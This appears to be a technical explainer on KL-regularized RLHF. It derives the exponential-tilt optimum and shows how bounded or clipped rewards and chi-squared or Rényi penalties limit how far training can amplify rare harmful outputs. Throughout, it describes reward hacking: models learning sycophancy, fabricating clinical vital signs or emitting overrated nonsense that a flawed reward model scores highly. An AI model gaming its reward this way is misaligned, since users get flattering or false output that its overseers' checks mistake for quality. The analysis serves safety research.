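# Bounding or transforming reward models to limit how far KL-regularized training can amplify harm

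## What does KL-regularized reward training do to a model's probabilities?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards responses that people prefer, when nobody can write a formula for a good response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect people's judgements on pairs of responses and fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgements. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In this last step, most implementations add a penalty that grows as the language model's probabilities move away from where they started.

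A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Reinforcement learning researchers call this assignment a policy. The base policy, π0, is the model before reward training, usually an instruction-tuned model. Many papers call it the reference policy. The proxy reward, r(y), is the score the reward model gives response y. It stands in for true quality, which is impractical to measure for every response. The formulas apply to one prompt at a time.

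### From comparisons to scores

Experts who give responses absolute marks often mark similar responses inconsistently, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, so developers commonly ask only which of two responses is better. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952, turns such verdicts into scores. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength r and that

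P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function.

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 2.2 gives the higher-reward response a 90% chance, 4.6 gives it 99%, and 6.9 gives it 99.9%. Developers fit the reward model by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

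The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The shift can even vary from prompt to prompt. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) notes that the data determine r only up to an arbitrary function of the prompt. A score of 7 therefore means nothing by itself. The shift has no effect on training with the raw reward, but it does matter when r is transformed non-linearly.

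The comparisons also don't limit how large a difference in reward can get. A pair with a gap of 5 contributes 0.0067 to the loss, and a pair with a gap of 10 contributes 0.000045. No finite gap brings the loss to zero, so when raters all prefer the same response, a wider gap always fits better. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if one response always wins, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite gap. This can also happen by chance in small samples. When 80% of people prefer a response, three raters chosen at random will all prefer it about half the time, and the fitted gap would then be infinite although the true gap is 1.4.

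Preference data for language models are often sparser than that. *ResponseRank* (2025) observes that responses in RLHF are typically unique texts. If a pair is judged only once, its observed win rate is 0 or 1, regardless of what people in general think. The same paper gives the classical condition for comparisons to determine the scores up to a constant: the graph of comparisons must be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from any response to any other. The condition fails if even one response has never lost.

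Real reward models' scores stay finite mostly because the models fit the data imperfectly. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting helps, because it leaves the later training step with rewards that a penalty can still counterbalance. Lambert reports that developers usually make only one pass over the data, to avoid overfitting, and that most reward models have no regularization beyond the comparison loss. Some add a regularization term, such as the one from Eisenstein and colleagues described in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, which penalizes the squared sum of rewards. This removes the arbitrary shift in the scores but does little to limit the gap between them, since +50 and −50 also sum to zero. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) addresses the gap with a regularized loss meant to moderate "excessive growth of the score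 margin" when preference probabilities approach 1.

Theoretical papers often assume that rewards are bounded. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) places the Bradley–Terry reward between 0 and 1. Taken literally, this means no response beats another more than 73% of the time, which is hard to believe when a good answer is compared with gibberish. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) assumes a range from −1 to 1 and notes that any bounded interval would work. In practice, the range is not always known. *Quality-Driven Curation of Remote Sensing Vision-Language Data via Learned Scoring Models* (2025) reports that training was very unstable when the scorer's raw output was used as the reward. The output's possible range was unknown and could extend well beyond 0 to 1.

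### The penalty and the best policy under it

Training maximizes some quantity u(y), which may be r(y) itself or a transformed reward, meaning r after somebody has clipped, squashed or normalized it. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π0(y))

The KL divergence of the new policy π from the base policy is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed each response's probability. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Developers estimate it by sampling responses from the model in training and subtracting the base policy's log-probability from the new policy's. The penalty is large when the new policy puts substantial probability on responses that the base policy hardly ever gave, but it grows only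 with the logarithm of their rarity. A policy that always gives the same response has a KL divergence of 6.9 if that response had a base probability of one in a thousand, and 13.8 if it was one in a million.

With a coefficient β that sets the weight of the penalty, the objective is

J(π) = E[u(y)] − β · KL(π‖π0),

where the expectation runs over responses drawn from π. The best policy has an exact formula. Define

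Z = Σ π0(y) · exp(u(y)/β) and π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(u(y)/β) / Z.

Dividing by Z, the normalizer, makes the probabilities π* sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives u(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β·log Z. Put this into J, and the terms in π0 cancel:

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. Lambert derives this result with more algebra, while *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses the compact identity. π* is called the exponential tilt of the base policy. This derivation does not establish whether a model trained for a finite time on sampled responses reaches π*.

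The density ratio, π*(y)/π0(y), equals exp(u(y)/β)/Z. Z cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt, so training multiplies the odds of y against y′ by exp((u(y) − u(y′))/β). Adding a constant to all the rewards therefore changes nothing, but small differences in preference can have large effects. Wang and colleagues consider two responses that beat a given reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. If the reference is already good, a person would see little difference between the two. Their Bradley–Terry rewards still differ by 2.3, so training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second against the first by about ten at β = 1 and about ten billion at β = 0.1. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart.

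*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a result from Korbak and colleagues showing that the tilt can also be interpreted as a Bayesian update. The base policy is the prior, the reward specifies a log-likelihood, and the strength of the penalty sets the size of the update. At β = 1, a reward gap of 2 amounts to evidence of about 7 to 1. A gap of 50 would amount to about 5 × 10^21 to 1, far more than any collection of human verdicts could support.

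### A worked example

For example, a prompt might have three possible responses. A is passable, B is better, and C is an odd one that the base policy gives once in a thousand tries. The reward model scores them 1, 2 and 5, and training uses these scores untransformed. At β = 1, the weights π0·exp(r/β) are 1.903, 2.209 and 0.148. Their sum, Z, is 4.26, and dividing each weight by Z gives the new probabilities. At β = 0.5, every exponent doubles, so the weights become 5.17, 16.32 and 22.03, and Z is 43.5.

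| Response | Base probability | Reward | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 1 | 0.447 | 0.119 |
| B | 0.299 | 2 | 0.519 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.001 | 5 | 0.035 | 0.506 |

With the weaker optimization, B becomes more likely than A, as it should, and C becomes 35 times more likely but remains uncommon. Halving β makes C the most common of the three responses, with a density ratio of 506.

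If the reward model scores C at 50 instead of 5, with β still at 1, C's weight rises to about 5 × 10^18, compared with 4.1 for A and B together, and the trained model gives C practically every time. The penalty cannot prevent this, because moving all the probability onto C adds only 6.9 to the KL divergence but at least 48 to the reward. Making C rarer in the base model would hardly help. If C's base probability were 10^(−20), too low for anyone to ever see it in testing, the penalty for always giving it would be 46, and C would still end up with 93% of the probability.

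Raising β is a poor remedy. At β = 10, C's share falls to 11.5%, but A and B are at 60% and 28%, so the better answer is slightly less likely than it was before training. When β is large enough to contain C's extreme score, the ordinary score difference between A and B, which training was supposed to exploit, has little effect on their probabilities.

### Reward scale and β are one setting

The tilt depends on the reward u and the coefficient β only through their ratio, u/β. Multiplying the reward by a constant therefore has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by that constant. For example, doubling all three rewards in the table at β = 1 gives exactly the β = 0.5 column. A coefficient is therefore hard to interpret without the scale of its reward. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) uses coefficients of 5, 50 and 500, far above the usual values in RLHF, because its reward, a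 negative mean squared error, is large in magnitude. Reward models also differ in scale, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* describes normalizing their outputs before comparing them as common practice.

Notation for the KL coefficient varies between papers, and β is easy to misread. Wang and colleagues write the coefficient as γ and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write it as τ, but some papers use β for its inverse. Dandapanthula and colleagues weight the KL term by 1/β and write the tilt as π0·exp(βu), so a larger β means stronger optimization. A β of 20 in their notation would be a coefficient of 0.05 in the notation used above.

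### When the score and the quality part ways

This matters mainly because C does not deserve its score. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising true quality, or while lowering it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), cites a stricter formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, which requires that expected true performance fall. The survey's examples include padding answers, agreeing with whatever the user believes, and fabricating reasoning that looks sound. Lambert adds a cruder example, repeating rare tokens that happen to raise the score because of an accident in the reward model's training. Lambert also cites a famous case from April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o left the model applauding a user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet". Reward hacking is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle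 that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

The exponential tilt makes overscoring rare outputs especially harmful. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a simple case in which the base model gives bad outputs with a small probability ε. Bad outputs have a true value of −1, but the automated judge gives them a positive score, called the margin. Good outputs have a true value and a judge score of 0. If ε is 0.001 and the margin is 1, the judge's mean squared error on the base model's outputs is 0.004, so it would look excellent when tested on ordinary samples. Yet with a KL coefficient of 0.1, the tilted model gives bad outputs 96% of the time. In their experiment on clinical notes, the bad outputs were fabricated vital signs, which the note-writing model seldom produced but the judge rewarded.

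Dandapanthula and colleagues correct the judge with expert labels where its errors would do the most damage. Another approach leaves the reward model's errors in place and changes the function of r that training maximizes, so that no response can become more than a fixed number of times as likely as it was before training, however badly it is overrated. Harmful responses that were rare enough to begin with would then stay rare. Which transformations of r cap this density ratio, and what are their drawbacks?

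## Why does a bounded reward limit harm, and what fails without one?

Suppose that every response the base policy can give to a prompt has a transformed reward between a lowest value a and a highest value a + Δ, so that Δ is the reward range. The normalizer Z averages exp(u/β) over the base policy's responses. An average is never below its smallest term, so Z is at least exp(a/β). No single response has a weight exp(u(y)/β) above exp((a + Δ)/β). Dividing the second by the first gives

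π*(y)/π0(y) = exp(u(y)/β)/Z ≤ exp(Δ/β).

Let H, the harm event, be a set of harmful responses, and let p, the base harm rate, be its probability under the base policy. Summing the inequality over the responses in H gives

π*(H) ≤ p · exp(Δ/β).

If the reward has a range of 1 and β = 0.2, the factor is exp(5), or about 148. A harm that the base policy produces once in a billion responses then occurs at most about once in seven million.

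The inequality holds however inaccurate the reward model is, even if it gives its top score to every response in H and its bottom score to everything else. But the guarantee does require that the harm is already rare, Δ/β is modest, and training reaches the tilt.

Both p and Δ are defined for a single prompt. If the same Δ applies to all prompts, the inequality also holds for harm rates averaged over prompts. If a user seeks out prompts where p is high, the inequality gives only a weaker limit on harm.

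### The odds form, and a case where it is exact

When exp(Δ/β) is larger than 1/p, the limit exceeds 1 and is useless. Odds avoid this problem. The odds of H after training are the total weight π0·exp(u/β) inside H divided by the total weight outside it. The first is at most p·exp((a + Δ)/β) and the second is at least (1 − p)·exp(a/β), so

π*(H)/(1 − π*(H)) ≤ exp(Δ/β) · p/(1 − p).

Training therefore multiplies the odds of harm by at most exp(Δ/β). This limit cannot be tightened without more information about the reward, because the odds grow by exactly this factor when the reward is Δ on every response in H and 0 on every other response.

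The rare-bad-outputs model of Dandapanthula and colleagues is an instance of this case, in which the judge's margin is the reward's whole range. In the earlier example, where p = 0.001 and Δ/β = 10, the simple limit is 0.001 × 22,026, or about 22. The odds form gives 0.957, the trained model's true rate of bad outputs.

The rarity of bad outputs also helps little in this model once β is small. Bad outputs reach half of all responses when β equals the margin divided by log((1 − p)/p). For a margin of 1, that threshold is 0.145 if the base rate p is one in a thousand and 0.072 if it is one in a million, so making bad outputs a thousand times rarer only halves it.

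Correcting the judge also takes many labels. If experts fixed its scores on 99% of the bad outputs in the example, the remaining 1% would still make up 18% of the trained model's responses. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that with K equally likely bad outputs, any method of choosing which outputs to label needs on the order of K·log K labels, and labelling samples from the base model needs about 1/p times as many.

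Their second experiment has the same structure. A language model answers trivia questions after the user has voiced a wrong belief, and the judge rewards agreement with the user. The base model gives the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. The exact tilt at a KL coefficient of 0.25 raises this to 37.7%, a 19-fold increase in the odds. A uniform margin of about 0.74 would produce the same increase. It would take more than 14,000 draws from the base model to see all 116 possible answers.

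### A ceiling is enough

The range Δ depends on the worst response as well as the best, so a very bad response can make it large. Suppose a tenth of the base policy's responses were gibberish with a reward of −100, and the best response had a reward of 5. The range would be 105, and exp(105) is about 4 × 10^45. But suppressing the gibberish in training cannot make any other response much more likely, so a better inequality uses only a ceiling on the reward.

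Suppose u(y) ≤ c for every response, and choose any threshold t. The responses with rewards of at least t contribute at least π0(u ≥ t)·exp(t/β) to Z, where π0(u ≥ t) is the base policy's probability of giving such a response. All the other responses contribute something positive. So Z is at least π0(u ≥ t)·exp(t/β), and

π*(y)/π0(y) ≤ exp((c − t)/β) / π0(u ≥ t).

If t is the median reward under the base policy, the limit is at most 2·exp((c − median)/β). This holds however low the rewards below the median are, even if they are minus infinity. In the gibberish example, if all the other responses have rewards of at least 1, then t = 1 and β = 1 give a limit of exp(4)/0.9, or about 61.

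The inequality holds for every t, so one can use whichever t gives the smallest limit. It is also easier to apply than a limit based on the range, because a few hundred samples from the base policy give a good estimate of the median reward, while sampling cannot establish the lowest reward any response could get.

A floor alone gives no such protection. In the earlier example, no response scored below 1, yet the odd response C, with its reward of 50, took almost all the probability. A floor combined with a ceiling gives the rewards a finite range, so no response can become less likely than exp(−Δ/β) times its base probability. Without a floor, training can practically eliminate a response, including a good one that the reward model scores badly by mistake. The ceiling also has to be near the rewards of ordinary responses. If c is far above the median, the exponent is large, and the inequality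 permits a great deal of amplification.

### A small KL divergence does not do the same job

Developers often monitor the KL divergence during training, and a low value might seem to guarantee that rare harms stay rare. It guarantees much less. Let π be any policy whose divergence from the base policy is at most K, and let q be its probability of harm. Sorting responses into just two groups, harmful and harmless, cannot increase the divergence, so

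K ≥ q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The right side is at least q·log(1/p) − log 2, so q ≤ (K + log 2)/log(1/p). A policy can get close to this limit by giving harmful responses with probability q and otherwise behaving like the base policy. The table compares the largest possible harm rates for a tilt with Δ/β = 5 and for an arbitrary policy whose KL divergence from the base policy is at most 5 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms).

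| Base harm rate | Tilt with Δ/β = 5 | Any policy within 5 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10^(−3) | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| 10^(−6) | 0.00015 | 0.41 |
| 10^(−9) | 0.00000015 | 0.27 |
| 10^(−12) | 0.00000000015 | 0.20 |

Every tilt in the middle column is also within 5 nats of the base policy, since the average log density ratio cannot exceed its maximum. The two columns differ because the tilt spreads its divergence over all responses according to a bounded reward, while an arbitrary policy can use all of its divergence to make H more likely. A policy with a measured KL of 5 nats could therefore have a harm rate of 0.00015 or of 0.41.

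### The same inequality in differential privacy

Privacy researchers have relied on this kind of inequality since 2007, when McSherry and Talwar introduced the exponential mechanism to choose a good output based on people's private records without revealing much about any one person. The mechanism picks an output with probability proportional to exp(ε·q/(2s)), where q scores how well the output suits the records and s, the sensitivity, is the most that one person's record can change any output's score. Changing a record alters each output's weight by at most a factor of exp(ε/2) and the normalizer by at most the same factor, so no output's probability changes by more than a factor of exp(ε). This property is called ε-differential privacy.

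In *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) observe that the exponential tilt is the same mechanism with the base policy added as a weight. They show that if two rewards differ by at most s on every response, the probabilities under their tilts differ by at most a factor of exp(2s/β). The harm bound is the special case where the second reward is constant, at the midpoint of the first reward's range. The tilt of the constant reward is the base policy itself, and s is Δ/2, so the factor is exp(Δ/β).

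Their theorem for RLHF concerns a reward model that is linear in known features of the response and fitted to n comparisons. Changing one rater's verdict shifts the fitted reward slightly, so it changes the probability of any sampled response by at most a factor of exp(ε). If the comparisons cover all directions of the feature space, ε shrinks in proportion to 1/(nβ). But ε also contains the term 2 + 2·exp(2B), where B limits the size of the reward model's parameters. This term rises from 17 at B = 1 to about 44,000 at B = 5, so here too the guarantee weakens as the bound on the reward loosens.

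Privacy does not guarantee harmlessness, because a reward model can be insensitive to any individual rater and still give an absurd score to a response that no rater saw. The privacy theorem limits the effect of any one verdict, while the harm bound limits how far the trained model can depart from the base policy. Zhang and colleagues also assume that training reaches the exact optimum. Their extension to imperfect training requires the trained policy to be close to the tilt on every response, which is a strong condition for a language model.

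### Heavy-tailed errors

Without a ceiling on the reward, the outcome depends on how often the base policy's responses receive extreme scores. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the reward model's error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential decay. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, the normalizer, which is the average of exp(U/β), is infinite at every β. The tilt then does not exist, and the training objective has no maximum.

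Their first theorem is that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. To prove this, they move a small probability, c/t, onto responses with rewards above t. This raises the average reward by about c or more. The divergence is roughly (c/t)·log(1/P(U > t)), where U is the reward of a response from the base policy. In a heavy-tailed distribution this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

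For example, suppose the chance of a reward above t is t^(−3), and one in 10,000 of a policy's responses has a reward above a million. The average reward rises by at least about 100, but the KL divergence is only 0.003. If the chance of exceeding t were exp(−t) instead, the same policy would have a divergence of about 100.

A second theorem shows that when the tails are light, a bounded divergence allows only a bounded increase in the average. A third extends the first result to language models, whose text is fully determined by the chosen tokens; stochastic environments need separate treatment. Together, the theorems imply that when errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed and true quality is light-tailed, the proxy reward can grow without bound while true quality is no better than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

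In the extreme case, the resulting policy is nearly identical to the base policy but occasionally produces an output with an enormous reward. The high average reward makes training look successful, although the policy is no better than the base policy. Kwa and colleagues point out that such policies are only one of many families with high objective values. They think that in actual training, both the reward and the divergence would more likely become very large, and the outcome would depend on the training dynamics.

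They also prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the true quality of the tilt goes to infinity as β goes to zero. Two further theorems replace the KL penalty with a simpler kind of optimization, which samples from the base policy and keeps only responses with rewards above a high threshold. Under slightly stronger conditions, heavy-tailed errors again leave quality at its average under the base policy, while light-tailed errors again let it grow without limit.

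The doubtful assumption is that the reward model's errors are independent of quality. Suppose quality has a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors with a standard deviation of 2, but only on responses within one standard deviation of average quality. A very high score is then far more likely to come from a mediocre response with a large positive error than from an excellent response, so raising the score threshold never selects for excellence. Gao and colleagues found in earlier experiments that quality fell under strong optimization, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence between error and quality explains the fall.

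#### Light tails are not a ceiling

Kwa and colleagues remark that a light-tailed or bounded reward function prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but for rare harms these two conditions are far from equivalent. Suppose the rewards of the base policy's responses have a standard normal distribution, which is very light-tailed. The tilt moves the mean from 0 to 1/β and leaves the spread unchanged. At β = 0.2, the mean is 5, and 16% of responses have rewards above 6, compared with one in a billion under the base policy. If those responses are harmful, training has made a very rare harm common despite the light tails.

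A model with a maximum response length has finitely many possible responses, so its reward always has a highest value and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers. For the same reason, an untransformed reward model has a finite Δ and therefore a finite harm bound, but nobody knows the value of Δ, and exp(Δ/β) may be extremely large.

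Where the bound is applied also matters. Kwa and colleagues warn against squashing the average reward, that is, maximizing σ(E[U]) minus a KL penalty. The policy with the one-in-10,000 jackpot raises the average by 100, which takes σ(E[U]) practically to its maximum of 1 for a divergence of 0.003. Almost nothing is left to gain from improving the other 9,999 responses, so every near-optimal policy stays close to the base policy's quality. Squashing each response's reward before averaging limits the jackpot's contribution to E[σ(U)] to at most 0.0001, because the jackpot occurs once in 10,000 responses and no squashed reward exceeds 1.

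Adjusting β to hold the KL divergence at a target value, as some implementations do, doesn't remove the problem either. Kwa and colleagues argue that once the average reward is large, a policy limited to a fixed KL divergence gains the most reward by making its rare hacks more extreme and letting the quality of its ordinary outputs decline.

#### What the 2024 measurements found

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined whether two real reward models had heavy tails: a small OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B, and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal for the small model on random text and for Starling on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous.

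Ordinary sampling gives little information about extreme rewards, so they also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method developed for attacking language models. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and an average reward only about 0.02 higher. This is the opposite of the heavy-tailed case, where a small KL divergence can produce a large gain in average reward.

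These results come from two models that were modest even then, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. They are reasonable evidence that catastrophic Goodhart was not happening in the open models of 2024, but they do not establish an upper bound on any reward model's output. Later attacks have found much stranger behaviour at the highest rewards.

### A stronger penalty instead of a bounded reward

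The alternative is to leave the reward unchanged and replace the KL divergence with a measure that grows faster with large density ratios, such as the chi-squared divergence. This is the average of the density ratio minus 1 over responses drawn from π, whereas the KL divergence averages the ratio's logarithm. For a policy that always gives a response with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy, the chi-squared divergence is 999,999 and the KL divergence is 13.8.

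In the three-response example where C scores 50, replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty at β = 1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 58%, 40% and 2.5%. B gains on A, as it should, and C's density ratio is 25. A large enough error can still raise C's probability to 50%, but this takes a score of about 1,000 under the chi-squared penalty, compared with about 8 under the KL penalty. In general, the required score grows with 1/p under chi-squared and with log(1/p) under KL, where p is the response's reference probability.

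Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee about true quality. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over the base policy's responses, and measure each reward in its own standard deviations under the base policy. Then for any policy,

true improvement ≥ (1/ρ) · (proxy improvement − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)).

With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, for instance, a proxy improvement of one standard deviation guarantees a true improvement of at least half a standard deviation. If the proxy improves by less than 0.6 standard deviations, the theorem doesn't guarantee any true improvement. The theorem applies however wrong the proxy is on individual responses, as long as the correlation holds on average. The jackpot policy shows that no comparable theorem holds for KL divergence when errors are heavy-tailed.

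Their RLHF experiment used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. Without any penalty, the true reward fell from the base policy's 16.37 to 9.16. With the best coefficient for each penalty, the median true reward over five runs was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared. The chi-squared runs varied less, but their advantage of 0.13 was slight, smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27.

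#### Rényi divergence

The Rényi divergence of order α, written D_α, forms a scale on which both measures have a place:

D_α(π‖π0) = log(Σ π0(y)·(π(y)/π0(y))^α) / (α − 1).

D_α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α goes to infinity. By Hölder's inequality, π(H) is at most (p·exp(D_α))^((α−1)/α). For a base harm rate of one in a million and a budget of 5 nats, the highest possible harm rates are as follows.

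| Order α | Highest harm rate within 5 nats |
|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.0013 |
| 10 | 0.00036 |
| Infinity | 0.00015 |

The guarantee in the last row holds for the exact tilt when the reward is bounded. A Rényi budget extends a weaker version of this guarantee to every policy within the budget, including one whose training stopped early.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study these penalties for rewards whose tails fall like exp(−x^θ), which are heavy when θ is below 1. The best policy within a Rényi budget of order α above 1 keeps only responses with reward r above some threshold t and reweights their base-policy probabilities by (r − t)^(1/(α−1)), which grows far more slowly than an exponential. They prove that the average proxy reward can then rise by only a finite amount,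 which grows like the budget to the power 1/θ.

That rules out infinite proxy reward at a fixed budget, but it does not show whether true quality improves. It also does not cover tails as heavy as the t^(−3) in the jackpot example, which decay more slowly than exp(−x^θ) for any positive θ. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem covers that case because it requires only finite variance.

In their first language-model experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against a small reward model and used a stronger reward model's score as a stand-in for true quality. They made the small model's rewards heavy-tailed by raising their size to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping the sign, which preserves the ranking of responses. At the eighth power, a reward of 1 stays at 1 and a reward of 3 becomes 6,561. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose at first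 and then collapsed as the small model's reward kept climbing. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score generally rose and levelled off.

The second experiment attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a much stronger reward model than those of 2024, by searching for token sequences it overrates, many of them nonsense. Under the KL penalty, its scores developed an unusually heavy upper tail, and a separate reward model's score of the decoded text rose and then fell. Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4 reduced the heavy tail, and both models' scores mostly rose together before levelling off.

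Both experiments favour the stronger penalty, but the first used the same coefficient, 1, for every order. Rényi divergence never decreases as α rises, so a higher order at the same coefficient is a heavier penalty, and some of the stability may come from staying closer to the base policy. Other reward models, not people, judged quality. Both experiments also left the reward unbounded, so they don't show how a Rényi penalty compares with a bounded reward under an ordinary KL penalty. The first experiment does show that a transformation that preserves every ranking can make stable training collapse, which makes it plausible that the opposite transformation would help.

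#### What each remedy assumes

Bounding the reward requires no assumption about the reward model's errors, but the resulting cap on harm applies to the exact tilt. It also assumes that differences in reward beyond the bound don't matter much. Kwa and colleagues give the counterexample of a stock-trading agent, which would learn to ignore huge gains and losses if its rewards were clipped. The chi-squared guarantee of true improvement assumes that the proxy correlates with quality on the base policy's responses, and the recommended amount of regularization depends on that correlation. The Rényi limit on harm doesn't require this correlation, but developers have to keep the actual divergence within budget. They can only estimate the divergence by averaging density ratios over samples, and the true average may depend heavily on a few very large ratios that the samples miss.

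Both approaches limit rare brilliant responses as well as rare harmful ones. If the base policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, a density ratio of at most 148 means the trained policy can solve it at most 148 times in a million.

Bounding the reward and changing the penalty also work together. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, assume rewards between 0 and R and add a chi-squared term to the KL penalty. This lowers the optimal policy's largest density ratio from the order of exp(R/β) to about 1 + R/β. The ratio falls from 148 to about 6 at R/β = 5, and from 485 million to about 21 at R/β = 20.

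They illustrate the benefit with a reward model fitted to n comparisons, none of which happens to include a certain bad response. The base policy gives that response a probability of 1/(2n). The reward model wrongly scores it at 1, while a safe response that makes up half of the base policy's output scores 0.5. With a KL penalty alone, the bad response gets a large share of the probability whenever β is below 1/(2·log n), which is 0.07 for a thousand comparisons. With the added chi-squared term, its share is at most about 1/(βn), or 3% for a thousand comparisons at β = 0.03.

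## Does clipping the reward supply the bound?

Clipping replaces any score outside a chosen range with the nearest end of that range. A fixed range caps the density ratio, but the cap is useful only when enough of the base policy's ordinary responses score at or above the top of the range. If the range moves with the policy during training, as in some published recipes, the useful part of the guarantee disappears.

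### Four operations with one name

Researchers use the term "reward clipping" for at least four operations. In the table, clip(r, a, c) equals a when r is below a, c when r is above c, and r otherwise. The running mean μ and standard deviation s are calculated from the rewards of responses sampled during training, and k and δ are constants.

| Operation | Transformed reward u | Changes during training? |
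|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | clip(r, a, c) | No |
| Fixed ceiling | min(r, c) | No |
| Running interval | clip(r, μ − ks, μ + ks) | Yes |
| Clipping after standardization | clip((r − μ)/s, −δ, δ) | Yes |

Clipping after standardization gives the same result as clipping r to the interval from μ − δs to μ + δs, then subtracting μ and dividing by s. The interval therefore moves as the running values of μ and s change.

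OpenRLHF, an open-source training library, clips raw rewards to a fixed interval, −10 to 10 by default, according to its *RL Training Guide*. The guide lists normalization by a running mean and standard deviation as a separate option. If both are on, it is worth checking which comes first, because clipping normalized rewards to ±10 limits the raw rewards to an interval that moves with the running mean and standard deviation. The default clip may be a later addition, because Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenRLHF*, listed reward normalization among their tricks for stable training, but not reward clipping.

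In TRL, Hugging Face's library, whether rewards can be clipped depends on the algorithm. *RLOO Trainer* covers a method that compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt. It has an option to clip rewards to a fixed interval, which is off by default. *PPO Trainer* covers proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves the policy in small steps, and has no option for clipping rewards. Its "cliprange" setting limits how much the policy gains from moving away from its immediately preceding version, but many small moves can still add up to a huge density ratio against the base policy. An older version of *PPO Trainer*, 0.11.4, had a setting for clipping scores, also off by default.

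Some published methods clip rewards to a moving interval. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) standardize rewards and then clip them to ±δ. Their recommended recipe, PPO-max, takes the mean and variance from the history of the run. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a fixed ceiling, min(r, 5), and a running interval from μ − s to μ + s, which they call Clip.

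### What a fixed interval guarantees

If the reward model's score is clipped to a fixed interval from a to c and the KL penalty is not clipped, the reward range is at most c − a, so the density ratio is at most exp((c − a)/β). For an interval two units wide, this bound is 7.4 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.2. With OpenRLHF's default interval and its default KL coefficient of 0.01, the exponent is 2,000 and the bound is about 10^868, which is too large to guarantee anything.

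A far better limit applies if some of the base policy's responses reach the ceiling. Let q be the base policy's probability of giving a response whose raw reward is at least c. Placing the threshold of the earlier one-sided inequality at the ceiling itself makes the exponent zero, which leaves

π*(y)/π0(y) ≤ 1/q,

so a harm event with base rate p has a probability of at most p/q after training. The coefficient β drops out, so the limit holds for every positive β, however small.

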